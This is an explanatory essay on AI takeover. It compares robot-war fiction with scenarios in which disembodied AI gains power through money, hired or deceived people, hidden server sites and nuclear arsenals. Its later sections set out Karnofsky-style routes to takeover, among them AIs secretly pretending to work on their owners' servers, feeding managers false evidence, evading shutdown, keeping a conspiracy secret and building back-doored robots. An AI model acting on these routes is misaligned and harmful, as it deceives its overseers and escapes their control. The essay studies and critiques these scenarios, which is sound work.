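# Robots, drones and bodies in AI takeover stories, compared with AI that arrived as software

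## What a takeover is, and what it means for an AI to have a body

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. Popular films mostly show it as a war in which armed robots hunt people through ruined cities. Part of the reason is practical. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report on workshops with more than 150 experts, says that film and television need bodies on the screen and that human form is the simplest way to bring a machine intelligence into a drama.

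The most capable AI of December 2026 has no such bodies. It runs in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers, and it works in text and code. Perhaps its most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. None of this work required a body. Some robots and drones carry AI, but the systems that write proofs do not run inside them.

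People disagree sharply about whether lacking a body makes an AI less dangerous. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the words "takeover" and "body" loosely.

### Four aims that stories run together

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the word "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and humanity loses power as a result. Bales sets aside cases in which a group of people use AI to seize power for themselves. A general who stages a coup with obedient drones disempowers everyone else, but a human is still in charge. The definition at the start of this section is slightly wider because it also covers control that AI systems gain through a slow handover that people come to regret and can no longer reverse.

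A related term is "loss of control", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI that copied itself onto hidden servers and stayed there might fit that description without yet having taken over anything.

Robot-war films tend to show a single army wrecking cities, defeating governments, ruling the survivors and building its own replacements. These are four different aims, and an AI would need different things to achieve each.

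Disrupting society means causing serious harm or disorder, such as a long power cut or the failure of payment systems. Disruption could kill a great many people and still leave humans in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI might lead to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and treats evidence that AI could cause severe disruption as support for a weaker claim than any of these. Populations live far apart in different circumstances, and some would adapt. Anyone who argues from disruption to extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

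Coercing a government means getting it to do something it would otherwise refuse to do, usually by threatening it. Bales calls illegitimate power of this sort domination, and distinguishes the ability to control people from the active use of that ability. On that view, an AI that could black out a country would have power over its government before making any demand. Coercion also requires a government that still functions, because a ministry that gives in must have staff who can carry out the instruction. Coercion can be short-lived, because a government that finds a way to remove the threat is free again.

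A further step is lasting control, in which AI systems would decide how society develops over the long run while people still ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. Bales uses the term disenfranchisement for people's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people could be permanently disempowered and still survive, and even prosper materially. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

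Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could maintain and multiply themselves after every human had died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself, because it would lose power once the power stations stopped.

The definition of takeover requires only one of the four, lasting control. Disruption and coercion may or may not lead to it. Self-sufficiency is also distinct from control, since a self-sufficient population of AI systems could in principle exist under human direction. How likely any of this is remains disputed. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

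### Models, agents, robots and drones

A large language model is an AI model trained on a very large amount of text. Given a passage, it calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process on the longer passage. Further training steers the model towards answers that people find useful or that a computer can confirm are correct. The output is still text, including program code.

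An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools. Today it usually has a language model at its centre. A surrounding program gives the model the goal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The program executes the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is complete or something interrupts it. Bengio and colleagues use a definition in which an agent does this with little or no human oversight and may delegate parts of the task to other agents.

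A robot is a machine whose movements are directed by a program. ISO's international standard for robotics terms, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), also requires some degree of autonomy in how the machine travels, handles objects or positions things. A robot doesn't need a human shape, so a welding arm in a car factory can qualify. One type is the humanoid robot, a general-purpose robot of roughly human shape that can work in places designed for people.

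A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The test in the US aviation regulator's rule (FAA, 2016) is whether anyone in or on the aircraft could intervene directly. The European Union's definition, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, covers both autonomous and remotely piloted aircraft. Either software or a person may therefore be flying a drone, and a large fleet may have a large staff of pilots.

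Teleoperation is the control of a robot or drone by a person at a distance. For aircraft, SKYbrary describes a system made up of a control station, which may be on the ground or on a ship, the vehicle, and a data link between them. The operator watches what the sensors send back and sends commands over the link. A video of a robot folding shirts may therefore show the skill of a person in the next room. A program could also use the vehicle as a body, because the vehicle responds to commands from the link whether a person or a program produced them.

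### Embodiment by degrees

Embodied AI senses and moves through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Disembodied AI runs on servers and acts only through data connections. The servers are physical objects that someone can unplug, but they cannot move around or handle other objects.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places embodied AI where robotics and agentic AI overlap. Many industrial robots have bodies but lack the autonomy and reasoning of AI agents, while chatbots and virtual assistants lack bodies. The paper also acknowledges that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term used to set recent products apart from traditional robots. The scheme works well enough for sorting products, but for thinking about takeover it obscures many intermediate cases, as a few ordinary systems show.

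A chatbot that receives typed questions and returns text can change the material world only through its readers, as when someone bakes a cake from its recipe.

The same model becomes an agent that can order goods once it has a web browser and a payment card. It still can't move anything itself, but if it orders forty bags of cement, warehouse staff and a lorry driver will move them, and none of them needs to know that software placed the order. Bengio and colleagues use "access" for the channels through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, and "permissions" for its authorisations to take particular actions, such as making payments. Both have changed here, though the model itself may be exactly the same as before.

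A program that runs a warehouse reads stock counts and camera feeds, starts and stops conveyor belts, sends wheeled carts down the aisles and tells human pickers which shelf to visit. Its sensors and moving parts are spread over a whole building, though nobody would call any one of them its body. Fiction has long included such systems. HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has no arms or legs, but it controls a spacecraft and turns off the astronauts' life support, as Stone (2025) recalls in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*. A study of fictional AI that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised has a category for such systems, "infrastructure" AI, which has little human appearance, is highly connected and does jobs such as managing facilities.

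A humanoid robot is embodied in the full sense, with its cameras, joints and hands together in one frame. Perlo and colleagues point out that an embodied system can hit or cut someone directly, whereas a purely virtual system can only cause harm through something else. Yet the humanoid may have less effect on the world than the warehouse program, because it carries only one box at a time. If the model that steers it runs on a distant server, the robot may also stop when the connection drops.

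An AI with more of a body, then, does not always have more power over material things. A takeover depends on the AI's physical means, meaning anything it uses to change the material world. These include robots, weapons, factories, laboratory equipment and people who act for the AI, whether for pay, out of conviction, under threat or without knowing where their instructions come from. A disembodied AI could therefore have very large physical means, while a humanoid robot in a locked room has almost none.

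The importance of the equipment matters as well as the amount. Bengio and colleagues call this "criticality", and their examples of critical surroundings include energy grids and financial systems. A program that schedules furniture deliveries and one that balances an electricity grid may be equally far along the scale from chatbot to robot, but a fault in the grid program could cut power to hospitals.

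### Binding constraints, and four views about robots

A binding constraint is the one shortage whose removal would change the outcome if everything else stayed the same. Suppose a bakery has one oven that bakes 40 loaves an hour, bakers who can shape 60 an hour, and enough flour for 100. The oven is the binding constraint. Adding a baker or more flour would leave output at 40, but a second oven would raise it to 60, where the bakers would become the limit. If customers wanted only 30 loaves an hour, the oven would not be holding the bakery back.

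A lack of robots is a binding constraint on an AI takeover only if supplying the robots, and changing nothing else, would turn a failed attempt into a successful one. The AI might lack something else that would stop it first. Bengio and colleagues hold that severe loss of control would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity. Robots would make no difference if the AI could not carry out a long plan, or if its operators would notice on the first day and shut it off.

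The answer can also depend on the AI's aim. An AI might have enough physical means to disrupt a society but far too few to manage without one. The answer can also change over time, because the abilities of software and the supply of robots grow at different speeds.

Four views about where robots fit into a takeover recur in fiction and in serious writing:

- The danger is the robot army, and a takeover would be a war against machines that can shoot.
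- An AI needs no body of its own, because it can act through computer networks and through people.
- People will hand over the machines, because giving decisions to AI cuts costs and wins market share, an incentive that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes, and because armed forces feel similar pressure.
- Robots are needed to finish, since AI systems could not outlive humanity until machines did the physical work that keeps them running, a point whose distance Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, dispute.

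## Robot armies in fiction, from R.U.R. to The Terminator

The idea of a takeover as a war against armed robots owes much to a few famous stories. Their plots are fairly specific about what the machines control at the start, how they get weapons, and who builds and repairs them. The stories differ on these points more than their shared reputation suggests, and some contain no robots at all.

### Machines that needed people to build them

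The narrator of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) visits a remote country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier. The novel has no robot soldiers. A treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which the narrator translates, persuaded the people to destroy the machines. The treatise warns about how fast machines are improving, rather than about any existing machine, and proposes destroying the most advanced ones while people still can.

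Butler's fictional author argues that reproduction need not be direct, so machines' inability to breed would not stop them from becoming a rival species. No steam engine ever built another, but each of its parts has its own specialised makers. Most ants and bees never breed either, and their species carry on. The author concedes that machines so far have only the "germ" of a reproductive system.

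In 1872 machines depended on people to run the workshops and to hear for them. When one locomotive whistled, the driver of another heard it and moved out of the way. Butler's treatise describes a future in which machines no longer need human ears. It also raises the possibility that people will live on the machines as parasites, each an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

Two human parties, the machinists and the anti-machinists, fight the civil war that follows, and the machines have no force of their own. Butler's narrator reports that the war lasted many years and is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, partly with newly invented weapons. They then wrecked the complicated machines and the engineers' workshops and burned all the treatises on mechanics, so that rebuilding would be hard.

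### Robots that could make everything except robots

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, and derives from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory mixes artificial flesh in vats and assembles it into robot workers. The robots have no power at first. The company sells them because they are cheap. One robot replaces two and a half workmen, and the price has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years.

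People then arm the robots in stages. When workmen in America revolt and smash robots, other people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then use robots as soldiers in their wars. By the second act, a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. Universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies.

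The robots in R.U.R. revolt after a scientist at the factory secretly makes some of them more irritable and more like people. Robots in the French port of Le Havre start an organisation and call on the others to join. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. One of the factory's managers estimates that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every human being, spare the factories, mines and railways, and then go back to work.

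The robots need old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make a robot, and the managers are less frightened than they might be because they think they still have it. The general manager, Domin, plans to escape with it on a gunboat and dictate terms within a month. But his wife, Helena, burned it that morning after learning that human births had stopped and that the flood of robots was making people superfluous. The robots storm the factory and spare only Alquist, a builder who works with his hands.

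In the epilogue of *R.U.R.*, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal in a year and have nine million spindles turning day and night, but their attempts to make new robots produce only shapeless clods. Eight million robots have died that year, and within twenty years none will be left. Their leader offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, which he doesn't have. Čapek leaves some hope in two newer robots who fall in love, but the robots' government has failed. It won the war and killed the people it needed before the robots were self-sufficient in Ajeya Cotra's sense.

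### A computer that rules by threat

*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, became the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In the film, the United States builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles. The designers give it its own reactor and surround it with a radioactive barrier to protect it from foreign enemies, but these protections also prevent the designers from getting in to switch it off.

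Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and the two machines begin exchanging information. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town, and the governments restore the link. From then on the machines give orders and people carry them out. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer because the machines have threatened Moscow, and guards watch Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, around the clock.

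Colossus has no robots, so people must also maintain its weapons. Forbin's team plans to use this access to disarm the missiles, with technicians replacing the detonation triggers with fakes during routine work over three years. Colossus discovers the plan and detonates two missiles in place, killing thousands. By the end it has drawn up plans for a larger complex on Crete, which would displace the island's 500,000 inhabitants. The film doesn't show who would build the complex, but only humans are available to do it.

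Colossus has turned coercion into lasting control. That control depends on a threat that stays credible and on surveillance good enough to catch sabotage by the people who service the missiles. If either failed, Colossus, a computer inside a mountain, would have no way to force people to obey.

### Skynet before the Terminators

*The Terminator* (1984) introduced the best-known robot in the genre, a killing machine with a metal skeleton under human skin. Skynet, the AI that sends it, starts out as an American defence computer system. A soldier from the year 2029 explains that the military connected it to everything and trusted it to run the whole system. It came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war. Automated factories later built the robots that hunt the survivors. Even then, the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses.

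*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet starts the war. The company Cyberdyne supplies computers that let stealth bombers fly without crews. Their record is so good that the government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and takes people out of the decisions. When its operators try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Russian weapons, which Skynet never controlled, therefore do much of the killing.

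In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers, with no central machine for the heroes to destroy. A virus is disabling military networks, and officers give Skynet control so that it can remove the virus, which turns out to be Skynet itself. Prototype robots kill the staff of a military base shortly before the missiles launch, so robots play some part in the first stage, but the nuclear strike decides the outcome.

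The Terminator films explain very little about how Skynet builds a robot army after the war. Skynet has just destroyed much of the electricity supply, the transport network and the industrial workforce, yet somebody or something must have run the first factory, supplied it with metal and parts, and repaired it when it broke. Čapek's epilogue to R.U.R. is about this kind of problem, but the Terminator films mostly begin after Skynet has solved it.

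### A recent enemy with no body

The enemy in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI that acts through computer networks instead of robots. It sinks a Russian submarine by making a non-existent vessel appear on the crew's instruments. The crew fire a torpedo, which comes back and hits their own boat. The Entity also imitates a colleague's voice to misdirect the hero, and it uses a human killer for work that must be done in person.

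In the second film, the AI takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one after another, while human followers work for it inside government. It still needs a physical place to survive the war it intends to start, so it tries to make the hero let it into a protected data vault in South Africa.

### Robots usually arrive after the weapons

| Story | Where the first weapons come from | When armed robots appear | Who makes and repairs the machines |
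|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | The machines have none | Never | People |
| *R.U.R.* | People arm the robots | Before the revolt, under human command | Robots run the factories but can't make robots |
| *Colossus* | The US government hands over its missiles | Never | People, under threat |
| *The Terminator* and its sequels | The US military connects Skynet to its weapons | Mostly after the nuclear war | Automated factories |
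| *Mission: Impossible* | The Entity breaks into nuclear arsenals | Never | People |

In both *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, the decisive event is a government putting software in charge of existing weapons. Skynet's robot army comes later, when it is hunting survivors. In *R.U.R.*, robots do the killing throughout, but there too people give them guns years before the robots turn them on their owners.

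Several of the stories that people remember for robots, or group with robot stories, are about a transfer of control that happens before any robot fires a shot. Five stories picked for their fame and variety can't show how common this order is across science fiction, and there are clear exceptions. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer can seize a city only by taking command of household robots that people have already bought.

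### The case for taking the robots seriously

Robot-army stories are still right that using force, holding territory and repairing machines all require physical means. Colossus can dictate to governments only because it can destroy cities with nuclear missiles, which is why Forbin tries to disarm the warheads.

Missiles are also a poor way to hold ground. They can destroy a town, but they can't search its cellars, guard a mine or bring in a harvest. An AI that wanted to use a country, or to hunt down everyone hiding in it, would need obedient people or machines on the spot. Skynet has killed or alienated the people, so it needs machines. Militaries now have armed drones, which makes this part of the story less fanciful than it was in 1984.

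The need for repairs may be the best part of the argument. Every weapon and server wears out, and whoever replaces the parts has a chance to sabotage them, so Colossus has to watch its technicians constantly. Robots that could do the maintenance would remove that weakness, provided they could also maintain and replace one another. Čapek's robots can't replace one another, and modern arguments that AI still depends on human labour raise a similar problem.

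Robots matter more for keeping power than for getting it. Colossus can have a man killed without soldiers of its own because frightened governments lend it theirs. An AI needs robots urgently when it has lost its human workers or can no longer trust them. An AI that avoided a war of extermination might put off that need for a long time.

### Learning to look for bodies

The main objection to the image of a robot army is that it teaches people to look for the wrong thing. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) contrasts the humanlike AI of the dominant stories with real systems that are distributed and embedded in larger ones. Its examples include software that helps doctors detect breast cancer and software that helps emergency services respond to floods. Someone who expects danger to come from an armed, humanlike robot might pay little attention to who has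 given such a system authority, and over what. In *Colossus*, the time to object is during the president's announcement, when nothing on the screen looks threatening.

The humanlike enemy is partly a Western convention. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts hyper-aggressive figures such as the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines appear more often as friends or tools. Its example is Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. Doraemon has a body too, so a body alone doesn't make an audience afraid.

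How far these stories shape what people believe is harder to establish. The Royal Society's 2018 report on AI narratives starts from the premise that people form a shared understanding of new technology through the stories they tell about it. That is plausible, but the report drew on workshops with experts, which can't measure the effect of a film.

*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a survey that the Royal Society commissioned in Britain. People were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This fits the idea that people fear AI more when it has a body. The difference is also partly sensible, because a car can run someone over, though a policing program could affect far more people without physical contact.

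*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked a nationally representative sample of the UK population what AI was, then presented eight common narratives about it, four optimistic and four pessimistic. About 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. Only two of the eight narratives produced more excitement than concern.

A quarter of the population confused AI with robots, but the survey doesn't show where they got the idea. It might have come from *The Terminator*, toys or news photographs of car factories. *Scary Robots* also found that narratives about automation were the best known, ahead of the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Even before chatbots, then, people associated AI with ordinary worries about work as well as with robot wars.

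Chatbots have since let the public use AI that has no body, but this has not reassured them. In the third wave of the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of the public reported using chatbots at least once a month, and people reported knowing more about AI than before. Yet a growing proportion expected AI's overall effect on society to be negative, and the words people commonly chose to describe their feelings included "scary", "worry" and "unsure".

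By 2026 the fear was more specific. In a King's College London survey reported by Euronews (2026), four in ten respondents thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, one of the survey's authors, described real concern about jobs, especially entry-level ones. These surveys asked different questions of different samples, so they can't show whether the image of the killer robot has faded or people have added other fears to it.

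Some of the opposition now concerns military use of AI, which is closer to how the older stories begin. Euronews also described "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of ChatGPT that gained support after its maker, OpenAI, signed a deal in February 2026 with the US Department of War. The deal allowed the department to use the company's AI in military operations.

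## The view that an AI needs no body of its own

Some of the earliest people to worry about AI had little interest in robot armies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed as science fiction the idea of a rebellion by robots that resent their low status. They feared instead that AI systems would take the energy and materials that people need to survive. Yet they supposed that the AI would have access to "autonomous robotics", and their short paper doesn't explain where it would get the robots.

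Four well-known stories from before ChatGPT do explain how an AI without a body could act in the physical world. In each, the AI begins as software that can do little more than send messages, and it gets most of its means of physical action through the people who receive them.

### From messages to machines

The oldest of the four is in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) replied to people who think that intelligence is no match for a gun, or for money. He argued that guns and money themselves exist because of human intelligence. Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them would have suggested that their descendants would ride in tanks, but they beat lions and wolves by inventing new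 ways to fight.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts with an internet connection and thinks far faster than a human. It places orders with commercial laboratories and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into handling what the laboratories send. This produces crude molecule-sized machines, which build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week, and that an AI with such machines wouldn't use marching robots.

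The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every mental skill. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, explains that an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

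Bostrom's AI begins as a program that improves its own design until it has all six of the cognitive superpowers he lists. It then hides its abilities while it prepares. It might hack into laboratory robots, persuade people to act for it, or earn money and hire them. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it either attacks people with weapons it has designed or covers the land with its own installations, leaving people nowhere to live. Bostrom says drones and automated factories might speed up the AI's rise, but he doubts they would make a difference. He writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the preparations.

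People have a much larger part in the story that Tegmark (2017) tells at the start of *Life 3.0*. Nautilus also published the story, as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. It has a stored copy of much of the web, but can output only messages and documents for the team.

The Omegas start Prometheus on a Friday morning and put it to work earning money that night. Programs it has written do small paid tasks on an online marketplace under thousands of fake identities. The team's money doubles every eight hours until the business makes about $1 million a day and further growth would attract attention. The Omegas then set up a media company to sell animated films that Prometheus makes. Three months after its launch, the company takes in more than $100 million a day.

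The Omegas spend much of this money on physical things. Engineers build data centres for shell companies, and the staff think they are running an ordinary cloud-computing business. Scientists receive research reports that seem to come from colleagues at other sites, though Prometheus wrote them. Within two years these teams are making better computer hardware than any before it. Robotics companies that the Omegas secretly control later replace most workers in industries such as mining, farming and construction. The Omegas refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could operate directly, because they fear it would escape. Their organisation eventually becomes a world government, helped by trusted news channels and candidates whom Prometheus has picked.

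The Omegas stay in charge throughout, so this isn't strictly an AI takeover. But it illustrates how an AI without machines or even an internet connection could greatly change the physical world if people carried out its plans.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both assume an AI far cleverer than any person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drops that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Its advantage is that it can exist in a great many copies.

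The number of copies depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra for an AI that arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies each working for a year.

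That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number by earning money to rent more computers and by researching how to run more copies on the same computers.

These figures are rough. The computing assumed for running each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and a tenfold increase would cut the total to 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central estimates would give more copies, because the AI would arrive later and need more computing to train. The argument would still hold if the estimate were quite far off, provided the copies really could do the work of skilled people.

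Karnofsky answers the objection that these copies have no bodies by asking readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet. They want to bring down our civilisation, and their only tool is the internet. Most people would presumably find that alarming, even though those humans could not physically act on Earth themselves.

I think comparing AIs to people on another planet works well against the idea that a mind must be physically present to be dangerous. But those people have one big advantage over the AIs because we can't reach them. The AIs would run on computers on Earth that belong to somebody, and the owner could turn them off.

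### An AI headquarters

Karnofsky accepts that the AIs would have this weakness. If their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

The AIs might get a site in several ways. A human ally could buy or rent it, so that on paper it belonged to a person. The AIs might win over allies with money, lies, threats, or a sincere promise to treat them well after the takeover. They might instead hide on the servers of the company that runs them and feed its managers false evidence that they are working hard. If AIs already operated many military drones, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

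The AIs at the headquarters would then make money, buy more computers and build more factories. They might develop weapons destructive enough to make governments hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. They might also help manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that would let AIs take control of the robots later. Karnofsky thinks the outside world could know that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly, yet remain unsure how serious the threat was. Once the AIs at the headquarters were strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere could join in.

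Limiting the number of AIs might not remove the danger. Karnofsky uses a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", to describe a world where most computers are not yet running human-level AI. In that world, a single AI could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some people and rent more machines. From outside, this might look like a small investment firm.

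### From earning money to superior force

Despite their differences, the stories share an argument with four premises:

1. Software can earn money.
2. Money and persuasion can get people to help.
3. Those people can supply physical means.
4. The physical means can grow until they outmatch anything that humans can use against them.

Earning money is the easiest of these to believe, since companies already sell the work of AI models, but there are limits. Prometheus exhausts its first market within days. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant argued that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate a single AI dominating share trading.

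An AI also has to keep what it earns. Banks can freeze accounts, and courts can seize assets. Prometheus avoids this problem because the Omegas own the companies and have good lawyers. An AI acting against its owners would need false identities or people willing to hold its money, and those people could steal the money.

Getting some human help also looks quite easy. People often work for employers they have never met, so an AI wouldn't need much charisma to hire a courier or an accountant, and AI systems have already got people to do small jobs. It is much harder to keep people's loyalty once they understand what they are helping with. The amount of loyalty required varies widely between the stories. Bostrom's AI may need only one person for one errand. The Omegas employ huge numbers of people who think they have normal jobs. Karnofsky's AIs need allies to look after property, perhaps for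 years, and may also need frightened political leaders.

People can help an AI get some physical resources more easily than others. Anyone with money can rent servers and warehouses, and the Omegas' data centres use only off-the-shelf hardware. Weapons are harder to get because governments restrict their sale, and a factory that makes them in quantity needs suppliers, staff and a great deal of electricity. An AI that already ran a country's drones could avoid these obstacles, but people would then have given it a body before it tried to take over.

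The weakest premise is that these means could grow into superior force. The AI would have to outgrow its opponents before they reacted, and they would begin with nearly all the world's armies and factories and have AI systems of their own. Karnofsky replies that such a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs worked together and shared goals that conflicted with ours, because the comparison that matters would then be between the total strength of AIs and that of humans.

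That reply assumes that AI systems built by rival companies and governments would side with one another against their owners. Karnofsky openly asks readers to suppose, "for some weird reason", that people consistently build AIs that try to overthrow humanity together. The essay is about whether such AIs could win. Someone who accepts its whole argument could still think a takeover unlikely because AIs would not want one or would not cooperate.

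The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different objection to Bostrom, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great power over it. This is a reasonable doubt about how much power extra intelligence brings, but it weakens Karnofsky's argument less, because each AI in that argument is only about as capable as a skilled person.

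Coercion also requires less than superior force. A headquarters that could threaten cities might coerce a government long before it could defeat one, though its hold would depend on the threat as much as Colossus's did.

### Switching off the servers

The most obvious defence is to turn the computers off. The AI headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario is meant to solve this problem, but it fits poorly with the argument from numbers.

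Running 300 million copies at once would take 3 × 10²² operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies used widely in 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the copies would need about 30 million H100s running at full speed. That is too many to hide in a rented building. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies, roughly as many as a large company has employees. They could do a lot of harm, but they wouldn't rival humanity in number.

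The AIs might get round this by doing research that lets more copies run on each chip, which Karnofsky expects in any case. Or most of them could stay on their owners' servers and pretend to work, but this would be hard to keep up, since a company that pays for the work of millions of AIs will notice if it gets no products. They would probably have to do most of their real jobs and plot with whatever computing power was left over.

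People might also be slow to shut the servers down, because they would have to know which AIs to distrust and would lose the work of each one they turned off. Karnofsky suggests that humans who kept shutting down suspect AIs would struggle to get much value from their own computers, while the headquarters continued to grow.

Shutdown is therefore a good defence against an AI that people discover early, while it runs in a few known places. It is much less useful once copies have spread to computers nobody is watching, or once a government has agreed to protect them.

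### Keeping the secret

Large conspiracies tend to leak. When a plan involves thousands of people, some of them will talk, for money or out of conscience.

The best reply is in Tegmark's story in Nautilus, where very few of the people involved need to know about the plan. The screenwriters, data-centre staff and scientists each see a small, innocent part of the work, and they can't reveal a plan they don't know exists. Real companies divide up confidential work in much the same way.

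Even so, the Omegas' success leads people to speculate that they have strong AI, and they have to run a disinformation campaign. They also spend months beforehand creating companies and false accounts, with no one watching them. An AI watched by its developers would have a harder time, because it would have to prepare during its ordinary work, and any record it left might give it away.

The AIs would have to keep the secret too. Copies of one model may be more reliable conspirators than humans, since they could all have the same aims. But for the same reason, investigators who caught one copy conspiring would have grounds to suspect the rest.

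Karnofsky expects some warning signs, including individual AIs causing trouble, but doubts that they would lead the world to stop using AI. The essay compares the situation to a revolution, in which opponents of a government mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then many of them act at the same time when they see a real chance. The comparison supports Karnofsky's view that warnings might not be enough, but it does not show that they would usually fail, since governments sometimes crush revolutions after early warnings.

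### The nanotechnology shortcut

Yudkowsky's AI avoids most of these difficulties because it needs human help for only a few days. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules in chosen positions, makes this possible. The central device would be a nanofactory. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it might fit on a desktop and could build large products with atomic precision from simple chemicals.

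If a nanofactory could also build another nanofactory, their number could double repeatedly. An AI that had one would soon need no workers, suppliers or ordinary factories. It might become self-sufficient almost as soon as it had any physical means, so people would have very little time to notice and respond.

Nobody has built such a device. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023), written by a computational physicist, describes what happened to the research. The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s and hoped to have working nanofactories on sale by 2030. It planned to finish the first three of its four stages, including the assembly of complex structures, by 2023. According to titotal, the collaboration never placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

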